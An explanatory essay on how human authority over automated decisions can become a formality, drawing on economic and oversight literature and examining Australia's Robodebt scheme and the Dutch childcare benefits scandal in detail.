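# Human decision authority that survives on paper but not in practice

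## What it takes for a person to make a decision rather than sign it

Many laws and organisations require a person to make certain decisions, whatever a machine recommends. These are reserved decisions. Caseworkers, judges, police officers, insurance doctors and military commanders make them, many now with a score or calculation already on the screen. The person may then keep the right to decide while the automated output determines the outcome. A person rubber-stamps an output when they approve it without making a judgment that could have led to a different result.

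Suppose two officials in a welfare office receive the same application for home care from a widower. The office's software predicts need from past medical spending and has ranked him below the cut-off. One official opens the file, notices that his spending fell in the year his wife died, telephones him and learns that he had stopped going to the doctor. She has the power to move him up the list, and she does. Her colleague has four minutes per case and a screen that shows the score and a button marked "confirm". To depart from the score, he would have to write to his manager, who has asked the team to limit such letters, so he confirms it. Both files end with an official's name and a date, and an auditor who read only that line would conclude that a person had made the decision in each case.

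### Why laws reserve decisions to people

Software needs a target that someone can write down and count. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how measurable substitutes replace larger aims, so that need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score and risk a probability. These substitutes may track the real aims well enough across thousands of people, but the widower's predicted cost did not reflect his need. A more accurate forecast would not have helped him, because his spending really was low. No measure that the system optimises includes fairness to one applicant, mercy towards one defendant or the need of one household, so protecting them depends on the person making the decision.

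Whether people do this well is a separate question. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list better judgment of single or unusual cases among the hopes behind human oversight, but they find the evidence on oversight mixed. They also repeat the old irony that designers build a system to outdo human experts and then appoint the same experts to supervise it. This irony applies more strongly when the supervisor repeats the machine's task, such as finding a tumour on a scan, than when she adds a consideration that was not part of the machine's analysis.

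The unusual case also has to reach her. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists among organisations' mistaken assumptions the belief that a system will automatically pass unusual cases to a person. The system may have no mechanism for doing so, and it may not detect that a case is unusual, since a file like the widower's would have looked ordinary.

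### Formal and real authority

The vocabulary for the gap between the two officials comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Their subject is the firm. A principal holds the formal authority, and an agent looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can investigate too. With probability *E*, which she raises by spending effort, she learns what every project is worth and picks her own favourite. Otherwise she learns nothing, and if the agent has found something (probability *e*) she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could leave her with something far worse. Let *B* be the value to her of her best project, α the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) the cost of her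 effort. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term is the value of deciding and the second is the value of rubber-stamping. She investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*)*B*. That quantity shrinks as the agent becomes more diligent or more closely aligned with her, so she scrutinizes a good subordinate less. If software takes the agent's place, a tool that is usually right gives its reviewer less reason to look, which is sensible on average but bad in the exceptional case when the tool is wrong.

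In one extension of the model, a principal who supervises many agents finds it harder to attend to each one, so she endorses more proposals that she would have rejected had she known more. In another, she investigates urgent decisions briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole give the example of an outside member of a thesis jury who waits for the finished document before getting involved, and by then usually has to accept it.

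The comparison with a public official has limits. The principal in the model bears the loss from a bad approval herself. In a welfare office, most of that loss falls on the claimant, so the official has even less to gain from checking. Overload also has a benefit in the firm, because a subordinate who expects little interference works harder to find good projects, but software has no such initiative to encourage. The model is a theory of how sensible people behave, illustrated with business anecdotes, and Aghion and Tirole themselves say that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find.

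### The requirements of real authority

A person has real authority over a reserved decision only if they have the information, time and competence to make it, the power to change the result, and freedom from penalty for changing it. Recent writers on oversight give much the same list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The agreement is encouraging, but these are arguments, and they do not show how much each requirement matters.

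**Information** has to include evidence about the person concerned and some knowledge of where the system goes wrong, as well as the score. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the reviewer should be able to see objections and request further checks. It also points out that whoever selects the evidence and the alternatives can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. A reviewer who may refuse has some leverage over that person. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the worst option.

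The **time** a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS compares checking that a photograph shows someone driving with judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The first takes a glance. If an organisation sets review times for the first kind of task and then assigns the second, its reviewers have no time to exercise judgment.

**Competence** requires knowledge of both the field and the tool. A person without medical training, for example, cannot usefully contest a reading of an MRI scan. The EDPS wants training to include examples of the system's failures, so that operators have seen wrong outputs before they have to spot one at work.

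A reviewer lacks the **power to change the result** when the only choices available are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure that ignores the reviewer's input. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line.

**Freedom from penalty** is the requirement that organisation charts are least likely to show. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overriding what a system recommended or calculated must not harm a person's career when their work is measured against a target for the number of cases closed.

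Sterz and colleagues base their own account on four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, including by staying attentive. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. The EDPS keeps three of these conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override when appropriate.

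| Requirement | Sterz and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access | Access to what the operator needs to understand and evaluate an output |
| Time | An influence on the conditions: pressure weakens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power | An organisational duty to allow enough time |
| Competence | Outside the definition, though it makes the conditions easier to meet | Training and expertise |
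| Power to change the result | Causal power | Means to intervene and override |
| Freedom from penalty | No separate condition; a duty to justify overrides may distort intentions | Agency, which depends on not fearing consequences |

Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS assign blame differently for the condition in the last row. For Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if he has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective if he also has fitting intentions. An official who could override the system but fears for his job still has a real, if unattractive, option. He remains responsible, and the defect lies in his intentions, unless the threat is so severe that he is no longer free in his actions. The EDPS assigns more of the defect to the employer and says that operators should not bear sole responsibility for meeting the conditions. The EDPS's view is more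 useful for determining who decides the outcome, because a penalty that reliably stops overrides leaves the decision to the system, whether or not the official is to blame.

Self-control and fitting intentions also cover failings that authority cannot fix, because real authority makes a decision the person's own without ensuring that it is good. An exhausted reviewer may have every item in the table and still miss the error. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist reviewer of university admissions who uses real authority to mark down candidates whom the system ranked highly.

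### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

Organisations often take these requirements for granted. The EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions includes the beliefs that operators know when to intervene, are in a fit state to do so, want to do so, and have an interface that lets them. The EDPS also rejects the idea that explaining the output will by itself improve review, since a coherent explanation can make a wrong answer more believable. An employer also should not treat the reviewer as a reason to deploy a defective system. People can miss subtle errors, and the promise of a human check may weaken the case for testing the system properly beforehand.

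The assumption with the widest consequences is that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that are formally made by a person but steered by a recommendation. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to grade suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but the facts it reports don't establish that, since officers may often have followed the tool because they had looked at the case and agreed.

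### Workload, incentive and deference

Three conditions can turn judgment into signing. They often occur together, but they have different remedies.

The workload condition holds when a reviewer has too many cases, or too little time for each, to examine them. It can hold even when nobody has a bad motive or trusts the machine. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal would prefer to decide for herself, but she approves because she has not had the chance to find out more.

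Under the incentive condition, the reviewer or the organisation has more to lose by disagreeing with the system than by agreeing. The burden can be small. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let outputs stand when they doubt they can explain themselves. The EDPS also cites the fear that the system will later prove right. In a version of Aghion and Tirole's model where reversing a project carries a fixed cost, the principal steps in when the stakes exceed that cost and lets smaller losses through. By the same reasoning, officials in a benefits office would contest the occasional outrageous result but leave many modest errors alone.

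The deference condition holds when the reviewer treats the output, or the rule behind it, as more authoritative than their own judgment. The best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces the idea to work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999. The contradicting evidence matters because relying on a system that has earned trust can be rational, and Sterz and colleagues accept that people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a tool performs well. This becomes a problem when a long run without visible mistakes leads them to stop checking, which psychologists call learned carelessness. People also defer to whoever wrote a rule, as when an official thinks a result unjust but assumes that the person who wrote the formula must have had the law right.

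Changing one condition at a time helps to show why officials don't override. If a manager doubles the time per case and officials still override nothing, workload was probably not the main cause. Officials need both time to read the case and enough job security to override without fearing a reprimand, because neither makes up for a lack of the other.

### Absent, barred, or free to act

The conditions explain why people sign, but only where signing was a choice. Three situations can leave the same trace in a file.

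In one arrangement, the organisation has removed the person who would judge each case. The system produces the result and sends it out, using rules that somebody wrote beforehand.

A person can also be present but barred from changing the result. The EDPS cites the algorithm that Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. An External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The bar can be partial. For example, an official might be allowed to correct a wrong date in the record but not to question the formula that uses it.

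In the remaining situation, the person is allowed to change the result but does not. This is the only situation in which workload, incentives and deference explain the outcome. If the rules forbid a person to change the result, more time or better training will not help.

A flowchart will not always show whether a person makes a decision or only signs it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by their causal part in the process. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a switch if it runs by default but they can intervene. Anyone whose signature is compulsory is therefore a gate, however routine signing has become, whether they are a clerk whom the rules oblige to sign or an official with full discretion. Baum and Laux accept that a person in the right causal position also needs capacity, information and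 authority. The British computer scientist and government adviser Tom Crick makes a similar point in a personal post, *Human rights in the loop* (2026). He starts from a parliamentary committee's statement that a human's "mere presence" does not amount to meaningful involvement, and adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available.

### What agreement with a machine can prove

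Agreeing with a machine does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. If the widower had been in good health, the official who telephoned him would have confirmed the score, and she would still have made a decision. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a high share of unchanged approvals may reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review. Baum and Laux make a similar point about a supervisor who watches without intervening. She changes nothing in the case at hand, but she would have corrected a defective output.

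Whether a person is rubber-stamping therefore depends on what they would have done with a different case, and the override rate, the share of outputs that people change, is not enough to show that. A low rate can also be misleading. Aghion and Tirole noticed that subordinates in firms stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject, so a powerful boss may rarely overrule anyone. Similarly, an agency's staff might rarely override its software because the agency adjusts it after every round of their complaints.

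How reviewers reach their approvals is better evidence of whether they are making decisions than the approvals themselves. Kasneci and Kasneci propose recording the time spent on each case and planting known errors to see whether reviewers find them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Written reasons are the weakest of these checks, since a hurried official can write them without considering the case. A test with planted errors is harder to pass without careful review, but it works only where somebody already knows the right answer. Judgments about mercy or need may have no known right answer, so an auditor would have to check whether the official considered the facts that could have changed the result.

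## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government programme that claimed money back from people who had received welfare payments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, compared the income recipients had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. Where the two differed, the department often estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing a longer period's earnings into equal parts, and demanded repayment based on that estimate. Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026) reports that 470,000 debts were wrongly issued.

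Only part of the Robodebt scheme was rubber-stamping, because in the online phase the system raised many debts without any official looking at the case. Officials who did handle cases had little power to question the method. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists four versions of the programme, beginning with a manual one in which people did the work that software later took over.

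### How officers checked a discrepancy before 2015

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Glenn (2017) was Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. He reported in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff ranked these by risk and investigated only about 20,000, because checking every one by hand would have cost too much.

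A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how a compliance officer handled a selected file. She read it for anything that might explain the discrepancy, then asked the recipient whether they could explain it. If they could not, she required the employer to supply more specific payment records. She might raise a debt only after investigating whether the person owed anything.

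Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but in limited circumstances and often because the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. Colleen Taylor, a former compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that it would have been "very rare" to calculate a debt using averages over an employer's whole reporting period (Coade, 2024).

These officers could obtain evidence about the person and close a file without raising a debt. The department had also limited the number of cases to what its staff could investigate, which left some real overpayments undiscovered.

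### What averaging does to an irregular income

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, the benefit a person may receive each fortnight depends on their actual income in that fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for a while gets help during that time. An annual total does not show how much a person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and receives benefits for the next 13 with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. Suppose also that the benefit rules ignore the first A$100 of income in a fortnight (the free area) and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar above it (the taper).

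| | First 13 fortnights: working, no benefit | Last 13 fortnights: no work, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as there is no benefit to reduce | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | None, as there is no benefit to reduce | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 |
| False debt | A$0 | 13 × 450 = A$5,850 |

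The person declared their income correctly in every fortnight and received the right amount, but the calculation produces a debt of A$5,850. More generally, let *Y* be the income the employer reports, *N* the number of fortnights over which the department spreads it, *b* the number of those fortnights the person spent on benefit with no earnings, *F* the free area and *t* the taper. As long as the benefit is large enough to absorb the reduction, the false debt is

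*b* × *t* × (*Y*/*N* − *F*).

The error depends heavily on *N*. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the department would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would bring this one to A$6,435.

Averaging can also favour the recipient, as Glenn pointed out. Someone on benefit all year who earns A$600 every second fortnight should lose A$250 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$3,250 in total. Averaging treats this as A$300 in each of 26 fortnights and reduces the benefit by A$100 each time, or A$2,600 in total. The reduction is smaller because averaging applies the free area even in fortnights when the person earned nothing. But averaging reliably produced false debts for people who moved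 between steady work and benefit within a year, whenever the employer's dates covered more time than they had worked and their average income exceeded the free area.

### The manual phase, 2015–16

After a pilot, the department began what Glenn calls an interim process on 1 July 2015. Staff investigated 100,000 discrepancies by hand, using the approach that the online system would later automate. According to the Royal Commission, the main change from the old procedure was that the department now treated the employer's figure in the tax data as the primary source of income information. It could raise a debt from that figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. A recipient who disagreed had to supply the evidence.

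An officer still handled each file but had much less to decide. In early 2016 Taylor objected in writing to her supervisor and the department's compliance help desk. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her complaint that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor added that this amounted to asking staff to commit fraud. According to Coade, the help desk dismissed her concerns, saying that people had an opportunity to explain. This did not address her objection, which concerned evidence that officers already had.

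Another officer, who worked on compliance from May to December 2015, testified to the Robodebt Royal Commission under the pseudonym Craig Simpson, and his signed statement is among its exhibits. He said he and his colleagues quickly noticed that calculations were based on invalid assumptions. According to him, managers replied that staff were not responsible for the policy and that their job was to carry it out, and in effect told those who raised concerns to shut up.

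On this evidence, the officers could use a payslip if a recipient sent one, but they could not reject the most important assumption, that a person had earned the same amount every fortnight. Taylor had already seen the problem but lacked permission to act on it.

Two witnesses cannot establish what every officer experienced, and people who testify about a scandal are unlikely to be typical. But Taylor's evidence is stronger than most recollections because she put her objections in writing at the time, more than six years before the Royal Commission began. The scheme's errors are also hard to blame on software alone, because the department adopted the faulty rule during the manual phase and raised false debts even while people were doing the work.

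### The online phase, from September 2016

The department tried the online system on about 1,000 cases from July 2016 and released it fully in September. It was soon sending 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the files officers had previously investigated in a year. The system notified people of the discrepancy and instructed them to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If they did not reply, or left gaps, it filled in the missing fortnights with averages. It then calculated a debt. The department deducted repayments from the benefits of people still receiving them, and it could send debt collectors after those who had left or take their tax refunds.

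The department had removed the official who would have judged each of these debts. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's designers wanted to minimise staff involvement and preferably eliminate it. They deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people had to respond online. The department also told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. According to Glenn, it stopped using its legal powers to obtain pay records from employers, which had been the officers' best way of finding out what someone earned.

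Only the recipient was left to check the figures, and recipients often did not know that this was their role. A person who logged on and saw the correct annual total might reasonably confirm it, because nobody had warned them that the system would then spread that total across fortnights in which they had not worked. By 27 January 2017, the department had based debts on averaging for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the online system, according to its own figures, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

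Karen Harfield, then general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that by around September 2016 she knew averaging was reaching more recipients than the department had intended (The New Daily, 2022).

Some officials still handled cases. Luke Baker was an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, who reconsidered decisions when recipients objected. Before Robodebt, the debt team sent an explanation of how it had calculated a debt. In testimony reported by InDaily (2023), Baker said that this explanation was missing under the new scheme and that staff had no training in reviewing decisions made by averaging. A reviewer in this position has the power to change a debt but lacks the information and competence to use that power well. A reviewer who lets a debt stand because he cannot tell how the department calculated it is rubber-stamping. Baker's testimony shows how this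 could happen, but not how often it did, which would require a count of reviews and their outcomes.

One official did override the system. Tenille Collins, a director in the department, testified that in December 2016 she switched off automatic debt-raising for everyone who had not answered their letters. She said that her superior, who has since died, screamed at her for about an hour on learning of this, and had threatened her job on several occasions. Collins believed that some months later the department went back to averaging the incomes of people who did not respond.

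### From officers' rankings to the federal budget

Simpson also described a spreadsheet that ranked compliance officers by the number of calls they made and debts they raised. Closing a file because the person owed nothing would presumably have helped an officer's ranking less than raising a debt. This is a simple example of the incentive condition, and it operated alongside the restriction on what officers could decide. SBS reported that a later public-service inquiry found an intimidating senior leadership and a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks, and that some senior people had given junior staff unsustainable amounts of work.

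The pressure for a high volume of reviews came from the budget. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The following month he approved further work on the proposal. The May budget included an expected A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from matching employment income. The plan involved 866,857 reviews covering the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, with gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, these reviews would have taken officers 43 years.

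The department could reach its savings only by giving up most of the work officers did on each file. Later budget updates added more years of past income to the programme, and the department told Glenn it expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 alone. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, gives the eventual savings goal as A$4.77 billion, including lower administrative costs. Simpson testified that officers never saw the targets and heard only whether they were meeting them, so the connection between these totals and his spreadsheet is an inference. It is plausible because a department that has promised ministers a certain number of reviews has a reason to count them.

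Officials warned against the plan before it reached Cabinet. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging did not fit the law. Macdonald quotes a November 2014 email in which David Mason, an acting director there, called the method flawed because the legislation assessed income by the fortnight. The paper that Morrison signed in February 2015 recorded the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

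Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The ministers clearly had the authority to refuse it, but the proposal left out the fact that gave them the strongest reason to. With so many other proposals to consider, they had little chance of discovering it.

The scheme saved less than the budget assumed. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The department had also overestimated how many people owed money and how much they owed.

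### The defence that recipients could correct the figures

The department argued throughout that it used averages only when people had not supplied anything better. Each person received a letter and could enter their real earnings. In early 2017 an in-house lawyer at Social Services advised that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" after offering a recipient that opportunity, but cited no statute or case.

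Glenn made the most respectable version of this argument in his report. He reasoned that an agency has to decide on the best information available and can decide again if it receives more. The system could calculate the debt accurately if people collected their pay records and entered them properly. About 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt after the department contacted the recipient, much the same share as under the old manual process, and he objected to critics calling this an error rate. He concluded that the debts were accurate, given what the department knew when it decided.

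That conclusion depends on information the department had chosen not to collect. It had stopped asking employers for records and then treated the lack of records as a reason to average. The comparison with the manual process is also less reassuring than it looks, because officers had investigated only the highest-risk files, while the online system was designed to work through all of them. Lower-risk cases should end without a debt more often. If the share without a debt stayed at 20 per cent, the department may have been raising debts that a manual check would have ruled out. The figure also doesn't show whether the debts it did raise were for the right amount.

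The chance to correct the figures was often of little use. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most would not respond. Many had moved since they last claimed. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about income as long as five years earlier, and some employers had since closed. People who reached the website could find it baffling. In the Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, a parent with many years in the public sector describes working through the form with a daughter and having no idea what some of the questions meant.

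Glenn criticised many of these problems, including the unclear letters, the poor staff training and the lack of help for people who could not find old records. The department added clearer messages and stopped applying the penalty automatically to people who responded. These changes would have helped someone who still had their payslips, but not someone who never received the letter or could not prove what they had earned.

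The defence also fails in law. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period their employer had declared. A recipient's failure to reply was not such evidence. Taylor had made much the same point more than three years earlier.

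### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People who objected to a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Appealing took confidence and some idea of how the department had calculated the debt, which its notices did not explain. Even so, several tribunal members set debts aside because average earnings could not by themselves prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

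These members had authority over the case before them and used it. But they sat on the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its decisions. The government could appeal to a higher tier, and the two departments had agreed that Human Services would refer decisions raising an important point of law to Social Services, which would consider an appeal. Human Services did not refer them. It complied with each ruling by obtaining other evidence for that person, and it kept averaging other people's income. Without an appeal, no higher tier considered the question, and the rulings set no wider rule.

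Social security law required the secretary of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. According to the Royal Commission's account in barnoldlaw, Social Services took little interest in these decisions until mid-2018, when Human Services referred one that found averaging unlawful. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. Social Services then asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered in August 2018, the firm advised that the law did not allow averaging. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

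The Ombudsman had not stopped the scheme either. In 2017, Glenn's office had doubts about whether averaging was legal but left the question out of its report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a former senior official at Human Services, admitted in testimony that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The outside reviewer's approval became one of the department's main answers to its critics, although the department had helped to write the report.

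### The Amato case, the refunds and the settlements

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers warned that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated it using other evidence, found that she owed nothing and hoped that this would end the case. If it had, the department would have repeated its tribunal strategy of removing one person's debt without changing the method.

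The second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That wording implies that a person considers the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient. In the online phase, the department had often sent out debts without anyone considering the evidence, and in the manual phase it had told officers to treat evidence as sufficient when it was not. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and recipients began a class action the same day.

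In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of that action. The government then agreed to refund every averaged debt that people had paid and cancel the rest. It reimbursed A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, on the day set for trial, it settled the class action on terms that included A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led claimants to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing total compensation to A$587 million, excluding the refunds.

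Published counts of those affected differ because they measure different things. The 470,000 figure counts debts, and some people had more than one. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible when the Royal Commission reported, spoke of 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily (2023). The 381,000 figure counts people who had paid money that the government later returned.

### What the Royal Commission recommended on automation

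The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, and the agency should explain in plain language how the process works and make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The report also recommends a public body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

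These recommendations rely on people outside the department being able to see the rule and challenge it, and none would require an official to decide each debt. That suits a scheme whose central fault was a rule applied to everyone. An expert with access to Robodebt's business rules could have found the averaging error without opening any files. Other recommendations deal with the people who did find it. The Royal Commission wanted Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, to consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. It also wanted the agency to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and called for publication of first-tier decisions with significant legal conclusions.

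According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. Accepting them did not determine how future systems would work, including the automated penalties for jobseekers that were later challenged.

### The anti-corruption findings of March 2026

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal body that investigates serious corruption. A deputy commissioner led the inquiry because the body's head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses in interviews and private hearings. They examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not the whole scheme.

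The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Both ranked far above the officers who processed debts, and both kept the truth from people who had the authority to object.

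The inquiry cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. They were Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as minister and later became prime minister; Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief counsel; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services. The Royal Commission, by contrast, had found that Halbert knowingly engaged in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The inquiry applied the definition of corruption in the anti-corruption body's statute, and its decision does not reverse the Royal Commission's conclusions about the scheme.

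Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result of the inquiry. The anti-corruption body referred no one to prosecutors because its findings rest on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and key admissions investigators obtained are not admissible in criminal proceedings. It also made no recommendations, because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on preparing budget measures and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

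## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. For years the tax authority, which pays this benefit, treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes and demanded back everything it had paid them. By one estimate, the authority wrongly labelled 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018 (Bouwmeester, 2023, *System failure in the digital welfare state*). Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021.

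Unlike the Australian department in Robodebt's online phase, the Dutch tax authority still had officials judge individual cases. Its software scored applications for risk, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Officials also started many fraud investigations without using the software to choose the cases.

### How the model scored an application

Suppose a Polish mother living in Utrecht applies for the benefit in 2017. Her application goes to Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division. The law gives Toeslagen eight weeks to pay an advance, so it normally pays before it can check the claim and recovers any excess later.

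From 2013, Toeslagen used a risk classification model to decide which applications its staff should examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, describes how it worked. Toeslagen trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. The model used these points to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1. An application scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones, but no single indicator could produce a high score.

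One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The mother in Utrecht is not Dutch, so her score rises. Yet she has as much right to the benefit as a Dutch neighbour, because the law only requires a citizen of another EU country to be registered with a Dutch municipality. The regulator pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with registration or a residence permit would have predicted entitlement better, but Toeslagen never used one. It dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

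The model was self-learning in the sense that Toeslagen kept retraining it with added examples. Officials' severity could therefore have influenced later scores. If the "incorrect" examples included applications that officials had rejected over a missing signature, the model would have learned to flag parents who forget signatures, along with any who were cheating.

### What the official and the parent could see

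An employee told the regulator that the model scored each month's applications and passed the 100 with the highest scores to officials. Toeslagen said instead that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, along with the highest-scoring ones below it. The director of Toeslagen said the checks were meant to catch errors early and spare parents a large repayment at the end of the year.

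The official who received the mother's file had considerable formal authority. He could look at what she had entered, contact her, ask for documents and approve the application in full or in part. Toeslagen could hold back the money in the meantime, but if he approved the application, it would pay her, including any arrears.

But he could not see which indicators had raised her score, as the tax authority confirmed to the regulator in writing. He knew that the software had flagged her file as suspicious but could not dismiss a bad reason for the suspicion. Had he known that her nationality was a factor, he could have checked her registration and set that concern aside. Without a specific concern to check, he might search the whole file for faults. One advantage of hiding the reasons is that an official who does not know that nationality counted against her cannot repeat the prejudice.

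The mother knew even less. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials asked parents for more evidence but often didn't answer when parents asked what was missing or wrong. She could send her contract, invoices and bank statements and still leave out what the official needed. If he then found a fault, even a minor one, he could flag her as a fraudster.

### The all-or-nothing rule

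Parents could lose their whole benefit over a minor error. A parliamentary committee that investigated Dutch fraud policy gave examples in its answers to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). It found cases where Toeslagen had reclaimed everything because of a wrong date of birth, a mistake in the hourly rate or the number of hours, a missing name or address for the child, a missing signature, or incomplete proof that the parent had paid the childcare provider.

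Two readings of the law produced this result. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and Toeslagen held that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of the costs had no right to any benefit for that period. Under the general benefits act of 2005, a person owes the full amount of a recovery, and Toeslagen read this as a duty to collect all of it, whatever the circumstances.

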